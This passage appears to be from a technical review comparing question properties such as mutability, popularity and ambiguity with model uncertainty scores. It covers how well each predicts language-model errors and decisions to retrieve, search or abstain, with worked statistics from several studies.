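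### Uncertainty and question features together

Marina and colleagues' classifier decides when a system should retrieve documents. Retrieved documents can help a language model answer some questions it would otherwise get wrong, but using them takes computation, and they sometimes mislead the model. An adaptive system therefore tries to retrieve only when the model needs help. The study used Llama 3.1 8B's answers from *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), a comparison of 35 retrieval methods in which retrieval based on uncertainty estimators often produced answers about as accurate as those from more complex systems, with less computation.

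The 27 features fall into seven groups. Three measure how well known the question's subjects are, using the number of Wikidata facts about them, their Wikipedia page views and their frequency in the document collection. The other four cover the type of question (such as a count or a comparison), its complexity, the relevance of the documents, and the model's rating of its own knowledge of each subject. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, as reported on the conference poster.

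| Basis for the decision to retrieve | TriviaQA | MuSiQue | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: never retrieve | 63.6 | 10.6 | 32.8 |
| None: always retrieve | 61.0 | 10.0 | 38.4 |
| Uncertainty scores combined | 63.8 | 11.0 | 39.3 |
| One group of question features | 62.6–64.0 | 10.0–11.0 | 38.2–38.9 |
| Everything together | 63.2 | 11.2 | 38.1 |
| Best hybrid | 64.6 | 12.2 | 39.3 |
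| Ideal decisions | 73.6 | 16.4 | 47.1 |

All the features combined had a lower average than any single group of question features. On Natural Questions, the uncertainty scores reached 50.2% and all the features combined reached 47.6%. On MuSiQue, the paper reports 10.6% for the uncertainty scores and 11.2% for all the features combined, while the poster reports 11.0% for the uncertainty scores. As in the evergreen tests, the losses must come from overfitting or chance. The best hybrid, which judging by its label leaves out frequency and popularity, only matched the uncertainty scores on average. Its lead on MuSiQue is about six questions if the test set has 500, a size that would fit the rounding of the percentages.

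Marina and colleagues call the two kinds of feature "more substitutive than complementary". The poster is slightly more positive, reporting "some additional signal" on MuSiQue. When the classifier had all the features, the five uncertainty scores were the most important on TriviaQA. On MuSiQue, the top five also included the probabilities that a question asks for a rank or needs several reasoning steps. But importance measures how much a classifier uses a feature, not whether the feature helps on new questions.

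Every hybrid retrieves once per question, yet on TriviaQA the hybrids score 63.2% to 64.6%, compared with 61.0% for always retrieving. The document-relevance feature probably explains the difference, because a system has to fetch documents before it can judge their relevance, and it can then decide not to show them to the model. The classifier that uses relevance alone also retrieves once per question and scores 62.6%. If this explanation is right, the hybrids reduce how much the model reads but not the number of searches. The poster's figure of 0.2 model calls per TriviaQA question for one hybrid is clearly an error, because every question needs at least one call.

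Answer accuracy after retrieval is also a poor measure of error prediction, and it doesn't measure calibration at all. The ideal policy amounts to a perfect error predictor, because it retrieves for the questions the model gets wrong without documents (36% of TriviaQA and 89% of MuSiQue). On MuSiQue, it raises accuracy only from 10.6% to 16.4%, so documents correct about one in 15 of the model's wrong answers. Catching 15 more wrong answers would therefore add about one right answer, and a substantial improvement in AUROC could barely change accuracy.

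The similar scores are also weak evidence that question features and uncertainty scores contain the same information, because a fixed policy does nearly as well as either. On TriviaQA, the classifier that used only question complexity never retrieved and scored 63.6%, compared with 63.8% for the uncertainty scores. On average, the uncertainty scores gained 0.9 of a possible 8.7 points over always retrieving.

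These results don't contradict the small average gain that Pletenev and colleagues, an overlapping group, found for evergreen predictions with the same model and datasets. They added one property to one estimator at a time and measured AUROC. Marina and colleagues started from several estimators, measured answer accuracy, and left the evergreen probability out of their features. A property can improve a weak estimator and still be redundant when added to a better one, as predicted ambiguity was in Staliūnaitė and colleagues' gated model.

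Question features require less computation than the uncertainty estimates. On Natural Questions, a system that used EigValLaplacian needed about six times as much computation per question as one that used popularity, and a system that used maximum token entropy needed 1.5 times as much. A designer without enough computing power for repeated sampling might use question features instead, even if they don't improve a sampling-based estimator when added to it.

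Properties might also be more useful for choosing a remedy than for adjusting the uncertainty score. In *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) propose using a model's hidden states to predict how often a fact appeared in its training text and how much the versions of it there conflict. A system would then search for documents when a fact is rare, such as the name of a small football club's coach, and let the model reason for longer when the training text names several coaches of a famous club. So far, they have tested only retrieval triggered by uncertainty scores. With Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, using semantic entropy to trigger retrieval gave 3.3 points higher accuracy than always retrieving.

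### Letting a classifier read the question

A named property reduces a question to one number. An error predictor could instead use a representation of the whole question, and researchers tried this with reading-comprehension models before chat assistants became common. Kamath, Jia and Liang had earlier trained an error predictor on 17 features in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). Fifteen came from the model's answer probabilities, including how these varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network. The other two were the lengths of the passage and the answer.

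In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang and colleagues gave error predictors an embedding of the question and passage, made by averaging the reading model's final layer over all tokens. The table gives AUROC with and without this embedding. Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to each passage, and SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer.

| Training data | Test data | 17 features | With embedding | Gain |
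|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, HotpotQA | the same datasets | 0.623 | 0.685 | 0.062 |
| SQuAD, HotpotQA | four other datasets | 0.607 | 0.669 | 0.062 |
| SQuAD, Natural Questions | the same datasets | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.015 |
| SQuAD, Natural Questions | four other datasets | 0.692 | 0.704 | 0.012 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | the same dataset | 0.537 | 0.635 | 0.098 |
| Six standard datasets | adversarial SQuAD | 0.522 | 0.543 | 0.021 |
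| SQuAD 2.0 | the same dataset | 0.592 | 0.619 | 0.027 |
| Six standard datasets | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.565 | 0.583 | 0.018 |

The paper describes its AUROC as the area under a plot of risk against coverage. A lower area would be better, but the paper treats higher values as better, so these are probably ordinary AUROCs.

The gain carried over fully from SQuAD and HotpotQA to unfamiliar datasets. With Natural Questions in place of HotpotQA, the gain was small on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A stronger baseline explains this better than poor transfer, which wouldn't affect results on familiar data. The model's top answer probability alone had an AUROC of 0.715 on SQuAD and Natural Questions, compared with 0.580 on SQuAD and HotpotQA, so the embedding had less to add. Transfer did fail on adversarial SQuAD, where most of the gain disappeared unless the error predictor had trained on similar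 examples.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an error predictor that read the question and passage with BERT, a general text encoder, and had no access to the reading model's internal values or confidence. On SQuAD and HotpotQA, it correctly classified 63.5% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 62.6% for the 17 features and 58.2% for the top answer probability. On the four unfamiliar datasets, the figures were 62.3%, 61.2% and 56.8%, respectively. In this test, the input text therefore predicted errors at least as well as the model's confidence did.

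Some of this success may come from telling the datasets apart. In a plot of the embeddings, SQuAD and HotpotQA were almost perfectly separated, but right and wrong answers were separated much less well. The reading model had been trained only on SQuAD, so it probably made more mistakes on HotpotQA. If so, knowing which dataset a question came from would help predict whether the answer was right.

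The T5-small model is closer to a language model answering from memory, because it received only the question. Using the question's embedding alongside the likelihood of the model's answer raised AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.866 to 0.929. Yet the share of questions the model could answer at 80% accuracy rose only from 10.4% to 11.3%. The model answered only 25.5% of all questions correctly, which limited how much a better ranking could raise that share.

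### Predicting success before the model answers

Recent studies try to predict from the question alone whether a large language model will succeed. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden state h at the last token of the question and averaged it separately over questions the model got right and wrong. A new question's score is its position along the line between the two averages:

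score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here w is the average for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers could learn about the answering model only from its graded answers.

On TriviaQA, the training dataset for both methods, the text classifier did slightly better than the probe. On new datasets, the probe beat the best alternative by 10 to 22 AUROC points for the birth years of notable people, 5 to 18 for the countries of cities and 4 to 15 for Olympic gold medals. No method predicted success well on GSM8K's mathematics problems. The probe worked reasonably well with 160 graded answers, and with 2,560 it matched the result from the full set of 48,540.

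Hidden states hold information about a model's success in a form that a simple classifier can use on new topics, and that is what matters in practice. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that this signal is missing from the question's wording. Strictly speaking, this can't be right, because the model computes its hidden state from the question. By the data processing inequality, the hidden state can't hold more information about that model's success than the text does.

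The study doesn't settle whether question-only prediction improves an uncertainty estimate, because its baselines were the text classifiers and confidence stated in words, not perplexity or semantic entropy. It also didn't test whether adding a named property such as ambiguity would improve the probe. But it weakens one argument for named properties, that a property classifier can learn from questions no model has answered. If 160 graded answers are enough to train a useful probe, doing without graded answers saves little work, at least for open models whose hidden states are available.

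Reasoning can make success harder to predict in advance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes on GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting. In predicting whether the majority answer from five attempts would be right, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, and a small neural network had 0.76. But in predicting the success rate, the neural network's performance declined more at high reasoning than the linear probe's, so a more flexible classifier is not a general solution.

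In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) explain how a classifier can predict a model's errors without detecting what the model knows about a particular fact. It can learn that the model is weak in history, or that yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B got nearly all the questions right in some subject areas and nearly all wrong in others, so the subject area alone predicts many errors. The classifier can also learn where the answer key is incomplete. For example, if the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader will mark "mathematics" wrong.

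Seo and colleagues estimate how much of a predictor's performance comes from the model by subtraction:

model's contribution ≈ performance with both sources − performance with the question alone

This formula attributes any information that the question and the uncertainty score share to the question. Suppose the question alone gives an AUROC of 0.70, the uncertainty score alone 0.74, and both together 0.76. The formula subtracts 0.70 from 0.76 and attributes the remaining 0.06 to the model, although the model's uncertainty score is the better predictor. Someone deciding whether to add a question property needs to subtract the uncertainty score's 0.74 instead, which leaves a gain of 0.02.

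Seo and colleagues find that existing detectors rely heavily on what they call "benchmark hacking", a term that seems too harsh for some of the signals involved. If a model is worse at history and its users ask many history questions, an error predictor should take that into account. But relying on such signals becomes a problem when the mix of questions, the grader or the model changes.

### Does adding uncertainty help a probe transfer?

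Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, tested whether features that don't depend on the dataset make an error predictor more reliable on new data. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 4,096 hidden-state values from the last token of a model's answer. They then added four or five "data-agnostic" features, which were uncertainty scores rather than question properties. The added features were the average and maximum of −log p and of token entropy for short answers, and the probabilities of the four options and the entropy over them for multiple-choice questions.

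Predictors that used only hidden states performed much worse on new datasets. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.796 when the predictor was trained on TriviaQA and 0.669 when it was trained on SQuAD. Adding the four uncertainty scores raised the SQuAD-trained predictor's AUROC to 0.782. The next table summarises all 36 transfer tests.

| Model and answer format | AUROC rose | Mean AUROC change | ECE got worse |
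|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 5 of 9 | +0.006 | 6 of 9 |
| Mistral 7B, multiple choice | 9 of 9 | +0.025 | 9 of 9 |
| Llama 2 7B, short answers | 9 of 9 | +0.058 | 8 of 9 |
| Mistral 7B, short answers | 9 of 9 | +0.040 | 7 of 9 |

All four drops in AUROC involved SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning. When Ha and Vo trained a predictor on SWAG with Llama 2, it gave some hidden-state values more weight than any of the uncertainty scores. They tried to correct such imbalances by keeping only the 300 hidden-state values most correlated with correct answers, but this did not help consistently.

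ECE got worse in 30 of the 36 tests, even though AUROC usually improved. When Llama 2's predictor had trained on SQuAD and Winogrande (another commonsense dataset), adding the uncertainty scores raised its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.659 to 0.776 but also raised its ECE from 0.075 to 0.155. A predictor can therefore get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones while its probabilities become less accurate on a new dataset. Ha and Vo treat the differences in ECE as negligible and point out that recalibration could reduce them, but that would require graded answers from the new dataset.

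Their transfer tables include no predictor trained on the uncertainty scores alone, so it is unclear whether the hidden states still help on new data or would be better discarded.

### When the learned link reverses

Uncertainty scores transfer fairly well because a low token probability is a sign of doubt on most datasets. The link between a question property and errors is less consistent because it depends on which interpretations of the question the grader accepts and how old the reference answers are. The link can also differ between models. One model may be strong in science and weak in history and another the reverse, but the predicted property would be the same for both because it depends only on the question.

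Suppose half the questions in the training data are ambiguous. Among answers with a confidence of 0.70, the model is right on 80% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the others. An error predictor learns these two figures and applies them to new data. The table compares it with a predictor that ignores ambiguity and always outputs 0.70, so its AUROC is 0.50.

| Data | Ambiguous: right | Others: right | Brier score, confidence alone | Brier score, with ambiguity | AUROC, with ambiguity |
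|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| New, smaller gap | 75% | 65% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| New, reversed gap | 60% | 80% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The reversal costs 0.03 in Brier score, three times what the property gained on the training data. If d is the accuracy gap that the predictor learned, d′ the gap in the new data and q the share of questions with the property, the gain in Brier score is

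gain = q(1 − q) · d · (2d′ − d)

provided that overall accuracy and q stay the same. The property therefore improves the Brier score only if the new gap has the same direction and is more than half as large as the learned one. Ranking is more forgiving. In the second row, the property still improves AUROC although it no longer improves the Brier score.

One way to limit the loss from a reversal is to use only part of the learned gap. If the predictor in the example halved the gap, stating 0.75 and 0.65 instead of 0.80 and 0.60, it would keep three quarters of the gain on the training data, and the loss after a reversal would fall from 0.03 to 0.0125.

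In one version of its method, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a language model to predict whether a given model will answer a question correctly, using only the question and that model's name. Including the name allows a single predictor to learn how questions relate to success for each model, but for a model it hasn't seen, it still needs graded answers or other evidence of what that model can do.

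*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) combines a cautious start with later correction. A language model rates each question from 0 to 100 for how likely a typical AI system is to answer it correctly. If nothing is known about the system being tested, its first predicted chance of success is

P(right) = 0.5 + 0.25 · (r/100 − 0.5)

where r is the rating, limited to values from 2 to 98. The rating can therefore move the prediction only between 38% and 62%. As graded answers from the system arrive, the method refits the weight of the rating with ridge regression, which keeps the weight small until the answers support a larger one.

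## Do question properties predict what a model does better than its uncertainty?

In an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whether a question's answer changes over time predicted the model's web searches much better than uncertainty did, but the uncertainty scores came from other models. Studies that measure a model's own confidence or knowledge find that these also predict whether it abstains or searches. No study has yet compared question properties with uncertainty on equal terms.

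### When GPT-4o searched the web

Pletenev and colleagues took 400 questions, half evergreen and half mutable, from the test set of EverGreenQA, their collection of questions labelled by linguists. In May 2025 they entered each question into GPT-4o's web interface and recorded whether the model triggered a search. They correlated this record with three kinds of predictor.

| Predictor | Correlation with searching |
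|---|---|
| Human evergreen label | 0.77 |
| Prediction of the EG-E5 classifier | 0.66 |
| Uncertainty of 11 open models | 0.20–0.36 |

Pletenev and colleagues call evergreen status "the strongest predictor of GPT-4o's retrieval behavior" and more than twice as informative as any uncertainty signal. Their conference poster gives the uncertainty figures as 0.20–0.34 and 0.17–0.35. Those ranges are for a different correlation, between uncertainty and the evergreen label, so they probably copied them from the wrong table.

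The 11 open models belong to the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, so the experiment compares a property of the question with the uncertainty of models other than GPT-4o. The researchers could have measured GPT-4o's own uncertainty on the same questions, because OpenAI's API provides its token probabilities, although the web interface doesn't.

A signal that accurately predicts when one model searches can still fail to predict when another model is wrong. EG-E5's output had an AUROC of about 0.5, or about chance level, for predicting Llama 3.1 8B's errors.

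### A balanced sample and a linear measure

A half-and-half mix of questions raises the label's correlation with searching. Suppose a model searches on 85% of mutable questions and 10% of evergreen ones. The correlation is

r = (a − b) · √( q(1 − q) / (s(1 − s)) )

where a and b are the two search rates, q is the share of mutable questions and s is the overall share of questions that trigger a search.

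| Mutable questions | Questions that trigger a search | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 77.5% | 0.54 |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows. Which row is closest to real use depends on what people ask. Most of the real queries in EverGreenQA were mutable, but they were all factual questions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots, which include programming, mathematics and other tasks that seldom need a search. ChatGPT searched in 6.1% of turns, Grok in 5.6%, DeepSeek in 4.8% and Claude in 2.6%.

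A balanced sample also raises the correlation for uncertainty, to the extent that models are less certain about mutable questions. A natural mix would therefore lower both correlations and might not change their order. Still, the design favours the label. Choosing the 200 questions with the highest uncertainty and the 200 with the lowest would have favoured uncertainty instead.

Linear correlation also treats a yes-or-no label and a continuous score differently. Suppose a model searches exactly when its uncertainty is above the median. A yes-or-no label that matched every decision would have a correlation of 1 with searching, but the uncertainty score would have a lower one, even though it determines every decision. The correlation is 0.80 if the scores follow a bell curve, and it can be much lower if they have a long upper tail, as perplexity often does. For example, it is 0.52 if the logarithm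 of the score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

Pletenev and colleagues don't state which correlation coefficient they used. A rank correlation would remove the effect of the long tail, but a continuous score's correlation still couldn't exceed 0.87 when half the questions trigger a search (see the section on popularity).

AUROC for predicting searches, rather than errors, is a fairer measure here. If the uncertainty scores follow bell curves and GPT-4o searched on about half the questions, their correlation of 0.36 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and the label's correlation of 0.77 corresponds to about 0.89. The label still predicts searches clearly better, though by less than the correlations suggest.

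### What each signal adds

Once the evergreen label is known, other models' uncertainty adds little to predictions of searching. Estimates from the published correlations show that the label alone explains 59% of the variance in searching in a linear regression, and that adding the uncertainty of any one of the 11 models raises this to at most 61%. The uncertainty of Qwen 2.5 72B alone explains 12%, and adding the label raises this to 61%.

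This doesn't show why GPT-4o searches. If it followed a rule to search on mutable questions, another model's uncertainty would correlate with searching only because that uncertainty is higher on those questions. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the expected correlation would be 0.26, the product of 0.34 (between its token entropy and the label) and 0.77 (between the label and searching). The actual correlation is 0.36, and it exceeds the expected value for all 11 models. The excess could come from GPT-4o's own uncertainty, or from differences among mutable questions, if those whose answers change fastest make the open models less certain and GPT-4o more likely to search.

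Now suppose instead that only GPT-4o's own uncertainty matters. Let that uncertainty correlate with the label at 0.85, with searching at 0.90 and with Qwen's uncertainty at 0.40. If the signals have no other links, multiplying along each path gives these correlations:

| Correlation between | Predicted | Published, Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and searching | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Qwen's uncertainty and searching | 0.36 | 0.36 |
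| Qwen's uncertainty and label | 0.34 | 0.33–0.34 |

The match is almost exact, even though the label has no direct effect on searching in this example. The assumed figure of 0.85 is hard to believe, because the label's correlation with a model's own uncertainty is no higher than 0.35 for any of the 11 models. But perplexity and token entropy are imperfect measures of what a model doesn't know, and the published figures don't rule this explanation out.

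### Shared causes

A fact that changes over time can make a model uncertain, because the training text contains several answers. Dey and colleagues give the example of Chelsea's successive head coaches. If the model searches because it is uncertain, the evergreen label predicts the search, but uncertainty is the immediate cause.

A company's instructions to its model are another possible cause. Amani and colleagues examined the search instructions for three OpenAI models, using copies that others had extracted and published. The instructions for GPT-5.3-chat call for a search on anything that could change over time, such as news, prices and government office-holders, and on difficult questions that outside sources might help with. The "Freshness" rule for GPT-4.1-mini applies when the model would otherwise refuse to answer because its knowledge might be out of date. If GPT-4o had a rule like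 GPT-5.3-chat's about changing information, it would search on many mutable questions however confident it was, and its searches would indicate little about what it knew.

Amani and colleagues tested the effect of these instructions by giving each model another model's version, using the same 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users throughout. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 prompts, compared with 478 when it had GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the instructions. But all three sets of instructions tell the model to search on time-sensitive topics, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would behave without such a rule. Training may also have built a similar rule into the models.

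Models from different companies differed even more on these prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok 4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. A question's properties are the same for every model, so they can't explain these differences by themselves. They can only help predict which prompts a particular model will search on.

The models tended to search on prompts that they answered less accurately without search. With search switched off, GPT-5.3-chat's answers scored 2.81 out of 5 for factual accuracy on prompts where it chose to search when it could, and 3.97 on prompts where it chose not to, as judged by another language model. The other three models showed the same pattern. This could be because the models searched when they were uncertain, or because they searched when a question was about a recent topic, since a model without web access answers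 questions about recent events badly.

### Wording

Words such as "current" or "latest" can make a model search regardless of what it knows. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) examined this in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* using 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about widely known facts, and half were about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models had probably not seen in training. About 58% of the news questions contained an explicit time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but only one of the questions about widely known facts did. The table gives the share of questions on which each model searched.

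| Model | News, with time cue | News, no time cue | Familiar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

Time cues can't be the main reason GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched, because both models searched on most news questions without one. Other details may have had a similar effect. For example, one news question is about which precious metal's price in New Delhi dropped by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams on a certain day, and that detail could mark the question as news even without the date. Mistral Small rarely searched unless the question had a time cue. However, the cued and uncued questions were about different events, so the differences in the table don't measure the effect of the cue alone.

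The prompt told the models to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know. Because of a programming error, GPT-5 mini never received this instruction, yet its search rates were close to Grok's. The instruction is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5 mini's behaviour, though OpenAI's own settings or training might.

GPT-5 mini also searched on many questions that it could have answered without searching. It searched on 92% of the news questions, but with search switched off it answered about half of them and got 72% of those answers right. Some of this success came from guessing among four options, and some from options that gave away the answer.

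### Does a model act on what it knows?

The evergreen label can't explain why a model searches on one question and not on another if both answers are fixed. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) uses 783 questions with fixed answers. They ask about facts tied to a particular time, such as who led a company in 2016, and all the facts date from before the models' training ended.

GPT-5-mini still searched on 78% of these questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 87%. The next table, derived from Kale's published counts and accuracies, divides the questions by whether the model answered correctly with search switched off.

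| Model | Searched if right without search | Searched if wrong without search | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 60% | 97% | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 95% | 0.30 |

Both models therefore searched more often when they lacked the answer. This finding links searching to what the models knew, not to an uncertainty score, and the models may have recognised hard questions from features such as an unfamiliar name. But the finding shows that searching depends on more than whether the answer changes.

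The best test of a model's own confidence so far concerns abstaining. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers. They first recorded each model's probability for the answer it chose, calibrated on separate questions. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, and fitted

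log-odds of abstaining = b₀ + b₁·confidence + b₂·difficulty + b₃·retrieval + Σ cᵢ·embeddingᵢ

Difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. Retrieval measures how closely outside documents match the question. The embedding terms are ten numbers that summarise the question's content, such as its topic and type. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the alternatives.

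Kumaran and colleagues compared a model's own confidence with properties of the question, which the GPT-4o search experiment did not do. But their questions came from SimpleQA, and Pletenev and colleagues point out that its creators had human annotators check that the answers don't change over time. The evergreen label would therefore have been almost constant, which makes the study a weak test of mutability, and the regression included no ambiguity label either. The experiment by Pletenev and colleagues balanced mutability perfectly, but it was a weak test of uncertainty because it took uncertainty from models other than GPT-4o.

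Kumaran and colleagues also changed confidence directly in one model, Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted its average hidden state on unconfident trials from its average on confident trials to get a direction for confidence. The model abstained less often when they shifted its hidden states along this direction and more often when they shifted them the opposite way. This is evidence that confidence causally affects abstention, which a correlation alone can't provide.

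A weakness of the experiment is that the researchers picked the confident trials using the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent an inclination to abstain. If so, its effect on how often the model abstained is unsurprising.

The confidence that models stated in words also predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for their token probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A signal can therefore influence what a model does without being the best predictor of its errors.

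Searching and abstaining can also have different triggers. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's tests, Mistral Small had a search tool but didn't use it on 152 of 191 news questions, and it chose "not enough information" on 90 of those 152. When it did search, it answered 38 of 39 questions correctly. Either its uncertainty led it to abstain but not to search, or it had a general tendency to abstain. If its confidence were measured only by whether it searched, it would appear confident on all 152 questions.

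Asking a model why it is uncertain doesn't solve the problem. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that models required to pick a reason for their uncertainty tended to choose missing documents or an ambiguous question over their own limited ability. A model's requests for clarification could therefore correlate with the ambiguity it reports even when the difficulty has another cause.

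### A fairer test

A fairer comparison would use the uncertainty of the same model whose behaviour is being predicted. Researchers should measure that uncertainty with search switched off, because search access changes the measurement. In Kale's study, switching search on raised the expected calibration error of GPT-5-mini's stated confidence from 0.10 to 0.27. Researchers should also try several uncertainty estimators, because a single noisy one would make uncertainty look less predictive than it is.

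Studies should measure uncertainty and searches on the same version of the model, with the same instructions. Half of Amani and colleagues' 1,000 prompts had triggered a search in the original ChatGPT conversations, but GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 14% of them when they ran it through the API.

The questions should be a random sample of what users ask, or the analysis should weight them to match what users ask. If 10% of users' questions are mutable but the sample is half mutable and half evergreen, each mutable question should count 0.2 times and each evergreen one 1.8 times.

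With U as the model's uncertainty and M as 1 for a mutable question, one can then fit

log-odds of searching = b₀ + b₁·U + b₂·M + b₃·U·M

and compare its predictions on new questions with those of two smaller models, one without M and one without U. The first comparison gives the added value of the property, and the second gives that of uncertainty. The product term allows for a model that always searches on mutable questions but searches on evergreen ones only when unsure.

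A question property can improve predictions of a model's behavior without causing that behavior. Prediction is enough for estimating how many searches a chatbot will make. To learn why it searches, researchers can edit questions one feature at a time.

| Original question | Edited question | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France today? | Wording only |
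| Who is Chelsea's head coach? | Who was Chelsea's head coach in May 2021? | Whether the answer can change |
| Who is Chelsea's head coach? | Who is Forest Green Rovers' head coach? | How well known the subject is |

Editing a question, for example by adding a date, can also change how certain the model is, so the researchers need to measure uncertainty for both versions. If adding "today" triggers searches while uncertainty stays the same, the wording is responsible. If a question about the obscure club's coach triggers more searches than one about the famous club's coach, mutability can't be the reason, because both clubs change coaches.

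Kale came close to such a test by rewriting 288 of the dated questions in the present tense, so that "Who was the CEO in 2021?" became "Who is the current CEO?". GPT-5-mini searched on 87.5% of the rewritten questions, compared with 78% of the full dated set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 91%, compared with 87%. But Kale chose questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, and doesn't report search rates for the same 288 questions before rewriting. The difference may come from the selection as well as the rewriting.

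Comparing each question with its own edited version would avoid this problem and wouldn't need a very large sample. If the edit made the model start searching in 30 of 200 pairs and stop searching in 10, the search rate would rise by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points.
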